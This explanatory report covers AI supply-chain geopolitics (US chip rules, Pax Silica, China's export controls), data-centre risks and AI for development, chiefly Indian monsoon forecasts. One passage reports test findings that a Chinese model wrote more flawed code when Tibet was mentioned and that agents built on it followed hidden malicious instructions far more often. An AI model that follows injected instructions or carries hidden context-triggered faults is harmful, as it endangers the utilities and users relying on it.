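Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting them in other countries' data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, is meant to stop this. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to foreign data centres that remotely supply a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres and chip sellers must also investigate who owns their customers. The rule exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products or posts.

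The rule may slow Chinese developers considerably. One of them, Moonshot, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the bureau sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with an American parent are exempt if they file reports. A Brazilian-owned data centre may therefore have to wait for a licence while a nearby American competitor does not. This makes some sense as a way to track chips, but it also pushes hospitals and utilities in those countries towards American cloud companies.

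The bureau threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. It has also formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip exports to most of the world. The government never enforced that rule.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States signed its first declaration. According to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai, 2026), 25 parties had signed by August 2026, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on expanding access to AI. Real Instituto Elcano's *Pax Silica* interprets the American aim as controlling bottlenecks in chip production while widening the market that pays for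 the most advanced technology.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its signatories only to general aims: building trusted cables and data centres, reducing "excessive dependencies", and protecting critical infrastructure from undue foreign control. It does not forbid them from using Chinese models.

On 15 November 2026, ten countries signed a more detailed text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden would probably sign within days, but no confirmation has been found.

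Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) gives the fullest account of the State Department's release. The declaration defines critical infrastructure as the physical and digital systems that support AI supply chains and essential services. Its published examples are ports, transport, communications, logistics, energy networks and the digital platforms that coordinate them. A town's water plant might count as an essential service, but the examples include neither water nor health. The signatories are mainly protecting the infrastructure that AI needs, rather than defending infrastructure against AI.

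They proposed working groups on five subjects:

1. policies that encourage innovation
2. the use of AI in important industries
3. cooperation on supply chains
4. safe harbours and secure supply hubs
5. the security and resilience of AI

The fifth group could help utilities, for instance by agreeing how much notice an operator should get before a government or supplier withdraws a model.

The declaration has no legal force and creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty-style obligations, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes. CEPA's *Pax Silica*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, had already called the wider initiative's commitments vague and its membership criteria unclear. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026)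 could not establish how much, if any, the department had spent.

Members of Pax Silica can still need licences under the American chip rule. Singapore helped to found the group and signed the new declaration, but four days later the rule made it one of the five countries that need them.

China objects to the whole arrangement. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, a commentary in the official newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the group an exclusive "small circle" that will raise costs and slow innovation. Splitting the supply chain probably will raise costs, but China, too, has begun to restrict what its companies may export.

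### China's offer to developing countries

China's main advantage is that its developers publish the strongest open-weight models. An engineer in Nairobi can download one for free, adapt it to Swahili and run it without an internet connection. The engineer still needs powerful computers, which often contain American chips.

The World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025, is meant to add diplomacy to this. According to Tanner and colleagues, 29 countries signed its founding agreement at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, where China's planning agency also published an action plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security, along with examples of successful AI use from more than 20 countries. This suits the many governments that told the UN they care most about building their own capacity. It is not yet clear how much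 money or computing power members will receive.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through a website, app or programming interface. It exempts technology that developers have already published and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

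A utility that has already downloaded a Chinese model would keep it under China's draft. It might have to wait longer for the next version, or never get it, if officials decided that the strongest models were too valuable to publish. The draft would not affect online access, which the American order cut off in June.

### Data centres in the host country

Hosting AI locally shortens the route between a utility and the model it uses, but it also gives the host country another site to protect. Britain has classed data centres as critical national infrastructure since September 2024.

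A data centre can disturb the power supply it depends on. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a power line in Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to backup power at almost the same moment. Demand on the grid fell by some 1,500 megawatts, and operators had to cut generation quickly to keep the grid stable. A sudden drop of that size would be much harder to manage on a smaller national grid, so the host country should settle how a data centre will respond to faults before connecting it.

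War is a further danger. In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain, according to Amazon, which advised customers to consider moving their work to other regions. Ukraine's parliament had similarly allowed government data to move to foreign clouds in February 2022, about a week before Russia's full-scale invasion. An early Russian missile strike then hit a government data centre, so keeping all the data in Ukraine would have been riskier.

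The risk of broken undersea cables is a reason to host AI models locally. In March 2024, damage to four cables off Ivory Coast disrupted the internet in about a dozen African countries. A water company in one of those countries could have kept using a model in a local data centre, provided the software didn't have to check a password or licence with a server in Europe.

The host government can usually close a data centre or cut its power, but the company that runs the computers can switch off a customer from anywhere, sometimes because of a third country's law. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU, but not India, imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after the cutoff.

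Governments can settle some of the terms on which AI is supplied by treaty. Estonia keeps backup copies of essential state data in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement that gives the site protections similar to an embassy's. Few countries have such an agreement for the AI their utilities use.

In the Philippines, the dispute is over who bears the burdens. The government has agreed to develop an industrial and data hub at New Clark City, about two hours from Manila, as part of Pax Silica. The site would be about the size of 3,000 football fields and could use up to 90 million litres of water a day, by official estimates that Maxwell cites. That much water would supply 600,000 people with 150 litres each a day.

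More than 70 organisations have formed a network against the project, and tens of thousands of people have protested. They fear that it will strain water and electricity supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. The 90 million litres is an upper estimate, and the hub may bring jobs. But the project, which its backers present as a way to secure supply chains, could make local services less reliable. The government could answer part of the objection by publishing who would lose water or power first in a shortage.

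### Are foreign models a security risk?

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned about American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models. The Record reported that their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs found that companies chose these models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to adapt. They called the trend a security risk, said removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

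The strength of the argument depends on how a utility uses the model. If it sends plant data to a service in China, Chinese law can oblige the company running the service to help the intelligence agencies. A downloaded copy running on a computer with no outside connection can't send the data anywhere. Some American companies host Chinese models themselves, which also keeps the data from the developer.

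A downloaded model could still give bad advice or write unsafe code. In November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike reported on tests of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. The model wrote code with serious flaws in 19% of cases when the request contained no politically sensitive terms, and in 27% when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this might be an accidental effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line. An engineer would have no reason to expect such a fault, and ordinary tests would probably miss it.

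Two months earlier, the American testing institute CAISI had found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were processing. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI abroad, so a test by a neutral country would be more persuasive. Both results are also for models now more than a year old. Neither shows deliberate sabotage, and there is no publicly known case of a Chinese model harming an essential service.

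Europeans worry about American suppliers for other reasons, one being that American law can require a company to hand over data it stores abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee this would never happen to French data. Howell (2026) complained in an opinion piece, *Pax Silica*, that the British government had joined the initiative without, as far as he could tell, any debate in Parliament.

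The evidence against American suppliers differs from the evidence against Chinese ones. Washington has cut foreign users off from a model, although it lifted the restriction after 18 days. The case against Chinese models rests on test results and on the fear of hidden behaviour, which testing cannot yet rule out. Barring these models from work that changes a plant's equipment or writes its control code seems a reasonable precaution. There is much less reason to stop a utility from using a downloaded copy to translate manuals. The chairs' warning about slow removal applies equally to American models used abroad.

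### Ways to depend less

| Remedy | If a foreign government cuts off access | If a cable breaks | If the model has a hidden fault | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Helps if they answer to different governments | Helps if one is local | Helps if staff compare their answers | Paying for and testing each one |
| Local hosting | Helps little if a foreign company controls the software | Helps | No help | Computers, power and staff |
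| Open weights on site | The copy keeps working | The copy keeps working | Outsiders can examine the model but may miss the fault | Skilled staff |
| Exit plan | Helps | Helps | Helps once staff notice | Regular practice |

A second supplier adds much less protection if it depends on the same equipment as the first. Suppose a utility can't reach its model 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. With a second supplier that was equally reliable and fully independent, both would be unavailable at once for only about 53 minutes a year. If half of each supplier's downtime came from a shared cloud service, the figure would be about 44 hours. The utility therefore needs to know where each supplier runs its model, as well as who made it.

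Local hosting can also concentrate risk. In September 2025 a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, took more than 600 public services offline, and many of them had no working copy elsewhere.

Open weights offer the best protection against a political cutoff, but a small utility may have no one who can install a 50-gigabyte model, secure it and notice when it becomes less accurate. A national water association or a local firm could run one copy for many utilities. Any fault in that copy would affect all of them, but they could split the cost of testing it.

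An exit plan lets a utility change supplier or do without AI altogether. Since September 2025 the EU's Data Act has required cloud companies to help customers move to a competitor, normally within 30 days of the end of the notice period. From January 2027 it also bans them from charging for the switch. A replacement model may still give different advice from the old one, so the utility should test a replacement before it needs one.

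The Kenyan company should fund its exit plan first, because the plan works whatever goes wrong and whoever made the model. It can then spend any remaining money on an open-weight backup or a second supplier. It should also ask its main supplier for several months' notice of any withdrawal, although no contract can stop a government from ordering an immediate cutoff.

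## Can AI serve sustainable development without weakening infrastructure?

AI can help poorer countries without making essential services more fragile if it gives advice that people can check and, when necessary, do without. The best evidence comes from India, where the government sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38 million farmers in 2025. The evidence for power grids and water pipes is much weaker, and most of the claimed benefits are still projections. Large data centres are a separate problem because one can use more electricity than a whole poor country.

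### The goals and the American playbook

In 2015 UN members adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals, with a deadline of 2030. Some, such as clean water and affordable energy, are directly about infrastructure. Others, such as ending hunger and improving health, are hard to reach without it. By 2024 the world was on track to meet only about 17% of the goals' targets.

USAID's *AI in Global Development Playbook* (2024) was the US government's main advice on using AI to speed this up. The State Department and USAID, the US aid agency, wrote it under President Biden's 2023 order on AI. They released the 46-page document on 23 September 2024, after consulting hundreds of officials, companies and charities. ICTworks' *Introducing the United States AI in Global Development Playbook* (2024) reprints its summary, which makes eight recommendations:

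1. teach AI skills and protect workers whose jobs change
2. build reliable internet and energy supplies
3. make computing power and data storage cheaper to use
4. create datasets that reflect local languages and conditions
5. test AI where people will use it, and publish the results
6. set rules that protect rights, privacy and security
7. make AI systems open and explainable
8. save energy and use AI against climate change

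The fifth is probably the most valuable, because a model that works in the United States may not work in India. None of the eight is about keeping a service running when the AI fails.

The order also required the playbook to adapt NIST's risk management framework to conditions outside the United States. The framework has four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. For a Kenyan water company that uses a model for chlorine dosing, "govern" would mean naming the person responsible for the model, and "map" would mean working out who drinks the water and what could go wrong. The company would then measure the model's errors on readings from its own river, and manage the risk by deciding when staff must switch the model off.

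*Mind the Gap*, an online critique of the framework, argues that it assumes capacity that many institutions in poorer countries lack. That is a fair criticism of the measuring step, which needs data and someone who can analyse it. But NIST describes its detailed suggestions as voluntary, and organisations can use as many or as few as they like. The Kenyan company could do the first two steps in an afternoon, and a university or water association could help with the third.

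### What happened when USAID closed

The playbook promised that the United States would "continue to support low- and middle-income countries through funding, advocacy, and convening efforts", as quoted in The Living Library's *AI in Global Development Playbook*. On the day of its release, the State Department announced plans to spend $33 million on related work, some of which depended on Congress. Eight companies pledged more than $100 million, according to the U.S. Department of State's *United States and Eight Companies Launch the Partnership for Global Inclusivity* (2024). Several of the pledges were credits for the companies' own services, which would help a new project start, but the project would have to pay for those services once the credits ran out.

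Just over four months later, on 1 February 2025, the Trump administration took USAID's website offline. In March Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that 83% of the agency's programmes were ending. These included AI projects to detect tuberculosis from the sound of coughs and to warn of famine, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Early Warning for Disease, Famine at Risk in USAID Tear-Down* (2025). The agency formally ceased to exist on 1 July, according to Devex's *Deep dive*.

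The playbook therefore lost one of its two authors and most of its funding. The review of work under Biden's revoked order has led to no known decision on the playbook. Anyone can still read and use its advice.

The closure had a more serious effect on the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, which governments, charities and the UN used to decide when and where to send emergency food. The network went offline in early 2025, and the State Department took several months to restore its funding. Torres and Baquet (2026), in *Where Is 60 Years of Data, Information, and Knowledge*, argue that the gap irreparably damaged its partners' trust. Both took part in the effort to rescue USAID's records, so they are not neutral, but the gap is not in dispute. The network stopped because the one foreign government that paid for it withdrew its funding, not because anything was wrong with its forecasts.

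### Monsoon forecasts for 38 million farmers

Indian farmers who depend on rain have to decide when to sow. Seedlings may die if a long dry spell follows the first rain, but farmers who wait too long lose part of the season. Until recently, public forecasts gave either local predictions for only the next few days or a single date for the monsoon's arrival at India's southern tip, which is a poor guide to when it will reach the rest of the country.

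*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI weather models on this problem. For forecasts up to 15 days ahead in India's main monsoon region, most models' average error was about two days smaller than that of a forecast based on past average dates. At 16 to 30 days, most did no better than that forecast. The models were also overconfident, so rain they rated 70% likely came less than 70% of the time.

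The historical average is a weak benchmark, however, because it ignores whether the rains have already started, which a farmer can see. Around 18° north, it gives a 9% chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June. But in nearly four years out of five they have started by then. If they haven't, the chance rises to 42%, because the rains start that week in 9% of all years and start after 26 June in about 21%. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical model, built from India's rain-gauge records, that updates the chances in this way. At longer range, the AI models alone could not beat this statistical model, so sending out their forecasts might have left farmers worse informed than before.

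The researchers then blended the statistical model with two AI models, one from Google and one from the European weather centre ECMWF. The blend outperformed each of the three models. By a standard measure of error in probabilities, its one-week forecasts were about 15% more accurate than the updated records alone, and it kept a smaller advantage up to four weeks ahead. In 2025 it predicted an unusual pause of almost three weeks in the monsoon's progress north.

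India's agriculture ministry sent the forecasts by text message every week, in five languages, to farmers in 13 states. The messages gave probabilities instead of instructions, because the same forecast can justify different decisions on different farms. Suppose a farmer gains $30 by sowing early if the rain continues and loses $100 if it stops. Sowing early pays on average only if the chance of a dry spell is below 30/(30 + 100), or 23%. A neighbour with drought-tolerant seed, who would gain the same $30 but lose only $40, can accept a chance of up to 43%. If the forecast puts the chance at 30%, the first farmer should wait and the second should sow.

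### Did the forecasts make farmers better off?

NewKerala's *How AI is Transforming Indian Farms* reports that 31% to 52% of farmers surveyed by government call centres in Bihar and Madhya Pradesh said they had adjusted their planting. Those surveys had no comparison group. Farmers adjust their planting every year, and some may have told an official caller what they thought the caller wanted to hear. Precision Development's *Monsoon onset forecast dissemination to farmers in India Kharif 2025* describes a better-designed survey in Odisha, which covered 2,058 farmers in 118 district subdivisions, 57 that had received forecast calls and 61 that had not. No results from that comparison appear to be available.

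The evidence that farmers respond to good forecasts in general is stronger. The University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* describes an earlier study of about 250 Indian villages, in which researchers randomly chose which villages received a forecast of the monsoon's arrival. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they expected planted less land, and those who received good news spent more on their crops. But that forecast did not come from one of the new AI weather models.

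The claims about money are weaker. In Precision Development's *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers*, the economist Michael Kremer, who worked on the project, said it was "likely generating more than $100 for farmers" for each dollar the government spent. This projection is less extravagant than it sounds, because sending the forecasts cost less than half a cent per farmer, according to the Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025). If that were the only cost, an average gain of 50 cents per farmer would be enough to reach that ratio. The commission also gives a figure of up to $141 per farmer, and *How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports savings of up to $560 from a World Bank study. Both figures are upper limits and shouldn't be multiplied by 38 million.

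Aitken and colleagues note that a cautious farmer might respond to an accurate forecast by buying drought-tolerant seed that yields less in a normal year. The farmer would be safer but, on average, slightly poorer, so a useful forecast could look harmful in a study of only one season's profits.

An education trial, though outside infrastructure, is an example of firmer evidence. Google DeepMind reported in June 2026 that eight weeks of teacher-led use of its Gemini tutor in Sierra Leone had raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. A gain of that size would move a student from the middle of a class of 100 to about 40th place. The trial assigned the tutor at random and measured learning, although the company was testing its own product. Stronger students gained most. Forecasts could easily benefit better-off farmers most in the same way, since those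 with savings and spare land have more ways to use them.

### Floods, power grids and leaking pipes

AI can now forecast floods on rivers that have no gauges, which matters most in poorer countries. In 2024, Grey Nearing and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that their model predicted extreme floods five days ahead about as reliably as the leading global system detected them on the day. Whether this measured gain in accuracy saves lives depends on what people do with the extra days.

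A 2020 programme in Bangladesh suggests that money can matter as much as a flood forecast. The World Food Programme sent about $53 each to thousands of households shortly before a flood peaked. Ashley Pople and colleagues found that households that received the money were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. The programme used a conventional forecast. A better model would have given more warning, but households would still have needed the cash.

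On power grids, AI can predict demand and the output of solar and wind farms, and help engineers find broken lines. Google and DeepMind said in 2019 that forecasting the output of American wind farms 36 hours ahead had raised the value of their electricity by roughly 20%. The comparison was with promising no deliveries in advance, which is a weak baseline. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that AI could shorten power cuts by 30% to 50% by locating faults sooner. That is an estimate of potential, and a utility with two repair trucks for a whole province would gain much less.

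Leak detection has the same limitation. Software can use sensors to pick out the sound of water escaping from a pipe, but the leak continues until a crew repairs the pipe. Before modern AI existed, Phnom Penh's water utility cut its losses from 72% of its water in 1993 to about 6% in 2008 with meters, new pipes, trained staff and repair teams rewarded for results. AI may help a utility that already has these things find its remaining leaks, but there is no known controlled trial from a low-income country.

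| Use | What people have measured | What is still projected or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Monsoon forecasts in India | Better accuracy up to four weeks ahead | Farmers' average gain in income |
| Flood forecasts | Reliable warnings up to five days ahead | Lives and property saved because of AI |
| Power grids | Higher value of wind power in one company's account | Power cuts 30% to 50% shorter |
| Leak detection | Large savings without AI in Phnom Penh | What AI would add |
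| Tutoring in Sierra Leone | Maths scores up by 0.26 standard deviations | Whether the gain lasts |

### When the model, the connection or the money fails

| Use | If the model is wrong | If the connection drops | If the funding ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monsoon forecasts | Farmers may lose seedlings and have to sow again | The last message stays on the phone | Farmers go back to the calendar and the sky |
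| Flood warnings | People stay in danger, or ignore the next warning | Radio, sirens and volunteers can still reach them | Villages may have stopped watching the river themselves |
| Grid forecasts | Too few power stations run, and the operator cuts off some customers | Staff use yesterday's forecast or past demand | Staff use older methods, if they remember them |
| Leak detection | Crews dig in the wrong place | Crews listen for leaks by hand | Sensors stop as their batteries run out |

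In the first and last rows, a failure mostly leaves people no worse off than before they had the AI. Failures in flood warnings and grid forecasts are more dangerous because people may have given up the older method by then. A service that depends on AI therefore needs a manual fallback that staff practise, such as having a volunteer read the river gauge or a control-room shift plan the day's generation without the software.

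One wrong forecast can also reach millions of people at once. In *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment*, the plant scientist Arun Shanker warns that a wrong early forecast can leave farmers with dead seedlings, lost time and the cost of sowing again. If farmers across several states had to buy new seed in the same week, there might not be enough. Local forecasts that give probabilities reduce this danger, because farmers in different places and circumstances will make different choices.

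Conventional forecasts also fail. On 15 May 2026 India's weather department predicted that the monsoon would reach the south coast five days early, but the rains were delayed (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026, *When the rains miss 'Ashar'*). The department had launched its own AI monsoon model that month (Mukherjee, 2026, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*), but no evidence links the model to the error. Farmers with little irrigation and poor local advice were least able to cope.

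Local data made the difference between a harmful forecast and a useful one in India, where researchers could correct the AI models only because the weather department had rain records going back 125 years. Many African countries have far fewer long records, so the same models may perform worse there without anyone noticing. Funding rain gauges may do more to improve AI forecasts than funding the AI itself.

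Whether a service can continue without its donor depends on local skills and running costs. A government that can run and correct its own model is much less exposed if a foreign supplier or aid agency withdraws. AI weather models make this easier, since many are free to download and need no supercomputer. The researchers behind the Indian forecasts have begun training meteorologists in Bangladesh, Chile, Ethiopia, Kenya and Nigeria. At half a cent each, messages to 38.8 million farmers cost at most about $194,000, which India can pay without help. A poorer country might be able to pay for the messages but still need help with staffing.

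India also introduced the service in stages. The ministry's text-message system had already carried forecasts to 9.45 million farmers before the AI programme began, according to Precision Development's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts*. The researchers tested the models on decades of past monsoons, including years before the satellite era, and tested the wording with groups of farmers. A grid operator could similarly run a new forecast beside the old one for a full year, to cover every season, before anyone acts on it.

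### How much electricity does a data centre use?

A data centre that draws a constant 100 megawatts (MW) uses 876 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year (100 MW × 8,760 hours). Chad, a low-income country of about 20 million people, consumes very roughly 300 to 400 GWh a year. The data centre would use two to three times as much electricity as the whole country.

Few developers would choose to build a data centre in Chad, and the effect on a larger grid would be smaller. In May 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced plans for a geothermal-powered data centre in Kenya. Its first phase of 100 MW would equal about 4% of Kenya's peak demand of roughly 2,400 MW. The companies also discussed expanding it to 1,000 MW, which would equal over 40%.

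The same 876 GWh would give 3.5 million rural homes 250 kilowatt-hours a year each, the amount the International Energy Agency treats as a basic supply. But stopping the data centre wouldn't connect those homes. Most of them lack electricity because nobody has built a line to the village or the family can't afford it.

The best argument for data centres in poorer countries is that they can help utilities raise money. A 2016 World Bank study found that only two of 39 African countries, Uganda and Seychelles, had power sectors that fully covered their costs. A large customer that pays its bills every month can help a utility borrow for power stations and lines, which may also benefit other customers.

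However, if the data centre opens before the new power station, everyone else has less electricity. A constant load is also hard to supply with solar power. Solar panels that produce on average 20% of their maximum output would need a capacity of 500 MW to generate 876 GWh a year, and the data centre would still need batteries or other power stations at night. And if the utility signs a long contract for a new power station and the data centre then leaves, the public has to pay. By 2019 Ghana was paying over $500 million a year for generating capacity it didn't use, under contracts signed when it expected demand to grow faster.

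Rich countries have had trouble with data centres' demand for electricity too. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, and in December 2025 the Irish regulator decided that new ones must provide generation or storage to match their demand. A poorer country could ask for the same and add two conditions: that the data centre is the first to reduce its demand in a shortage, and that its owner pays for any power station it leaves behind. A small country may lose the investment by asking, but an investor who refuses both conditions expects local households to bear the risk of shortages and of paying for abandoned power stations.

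None of the useful tools described above needs a 100 MW data centre nearby. ECMWF says its AI model makes a forecast with about a thousandth of the energy its conventional model uses. A government can decide against hosting a data centre and still get good monsoon forecasts.

### What development banks and UN agencies fund and require

The World Bank promotes what it calls "small AI", meaning cheap tools for particular jobs that run on ordinary devices. Its *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) describes how farmers can use basic smartphones to get advice in their own languages on crops, pests, weather and markets. The bank also finances the electricity and data centres that AI depends on. With the African Development Bank, it aims to connect 300 million Africans to electricity by 2030. Its private-sector arm, the International Finance Corporation, agreed in 2025 to lend $100 million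 to Raxio, a company that builds data centres in Africa.

Governments that borrow from the World Bank for a project have to assess its environmental and social risks, consult the people it affects and give them a way to complain. Assessments under these rules, in force since 2018, should reveal whether a data centre would take a town's water. None of the rules' ten standards is specifically about AI, so assessments are less likely to reveal that a model controlling chemical dosing at a water treatment plant was never tested on floodwater. The bank could close much of this gap by requiring a manual fallback, a test on local data and a budget for running costs whenever a loan pays for AI in an essential service.

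UN agencies mostly fund smaller projects. Their Systematic Observations Financing Facility pays poorer countries to install weather stations, and keeps paying as long as the stations send usable data to other countries. This is better than a one-off grant because it covers maintenance and rewards countries for keeping the stations working. The UN's 2022 principles for its own use of AI call for human oversight and avoiding harm, but they bind only the agencies, not the governments the agencies help.

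Other organisations have partly replaced the playbook as a source of advice. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, published a guide for developers and funders on testing generative AI (Sheng Chia and Ohlenburg (2026), in *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook*). The International Growth Centre, a research group based in London, wrote one for governments. Neither guide is backed by an aid budget like USAID's.

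### Access first or safeguards first?

Kulkarni writes that the World Bank's August 2026 report urged developing countries to adopt small, cheap AI tools quickly to avoid missing out. Many governments agree, and at the UN's consultation before Geneva they ranked building capacity above safety. They have a good case. Farmers lose out every season they go without a better forecast, and a ministry that waits for perfect rules may wait for years. Safeguards that suit a German power company could also make useful tools too expensive for a Kenyan one.

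Those who put safeguards first reply that poorer countries have less to fall back on. A bad forecast that cuts into a rich farmer's profit could leave a poor farmer without the year's food. Fallbacks are also harder to add later, once the old staff have left and the new system is the only one. The International Growth Centre (IGC) considers stronger safeguards "non-negotiable" when governments use AI for decisions such as who gets help. Its *AI Playbook for Government* advises starting with low-risk internal uses, such as sorting records, and measuring the gains.

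The Indian forecasts don't fit that advice very well, since they were neither internal nor low-risk. A ministry that insisted on starting with internal, low-risk uses would have left 38 million farmers without them in an unusually difficult year. But the researchers still put testing before access. They rejected the plain AI forecasts, which were ready to send, because their tests showed that farmers might be better off without them. The testing was fairly quick, since an AI model can rerun decades of past weather with little computing power.

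It seems better to decide how soon to deploy AI by considering what happens when it is wrong. If it only advises and people keep their old methods, a government can start soon with a small group and measure the results as it expands. If the AI controls pumps or power lines, or decides whose water to cut in a drought, the government should set up a fallback and run local tests first, even if that delays deployment by a season. Flood warnings fall between the two, because people can die if warnings are withheld or if a village comes to believe it no longer needs to watch the river.

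The famine network's closure suggests that before governments accept a tool, they should ask who will pay for it in its tenth year. It also suggests that donors who want fast access should be willing to cover that cost.
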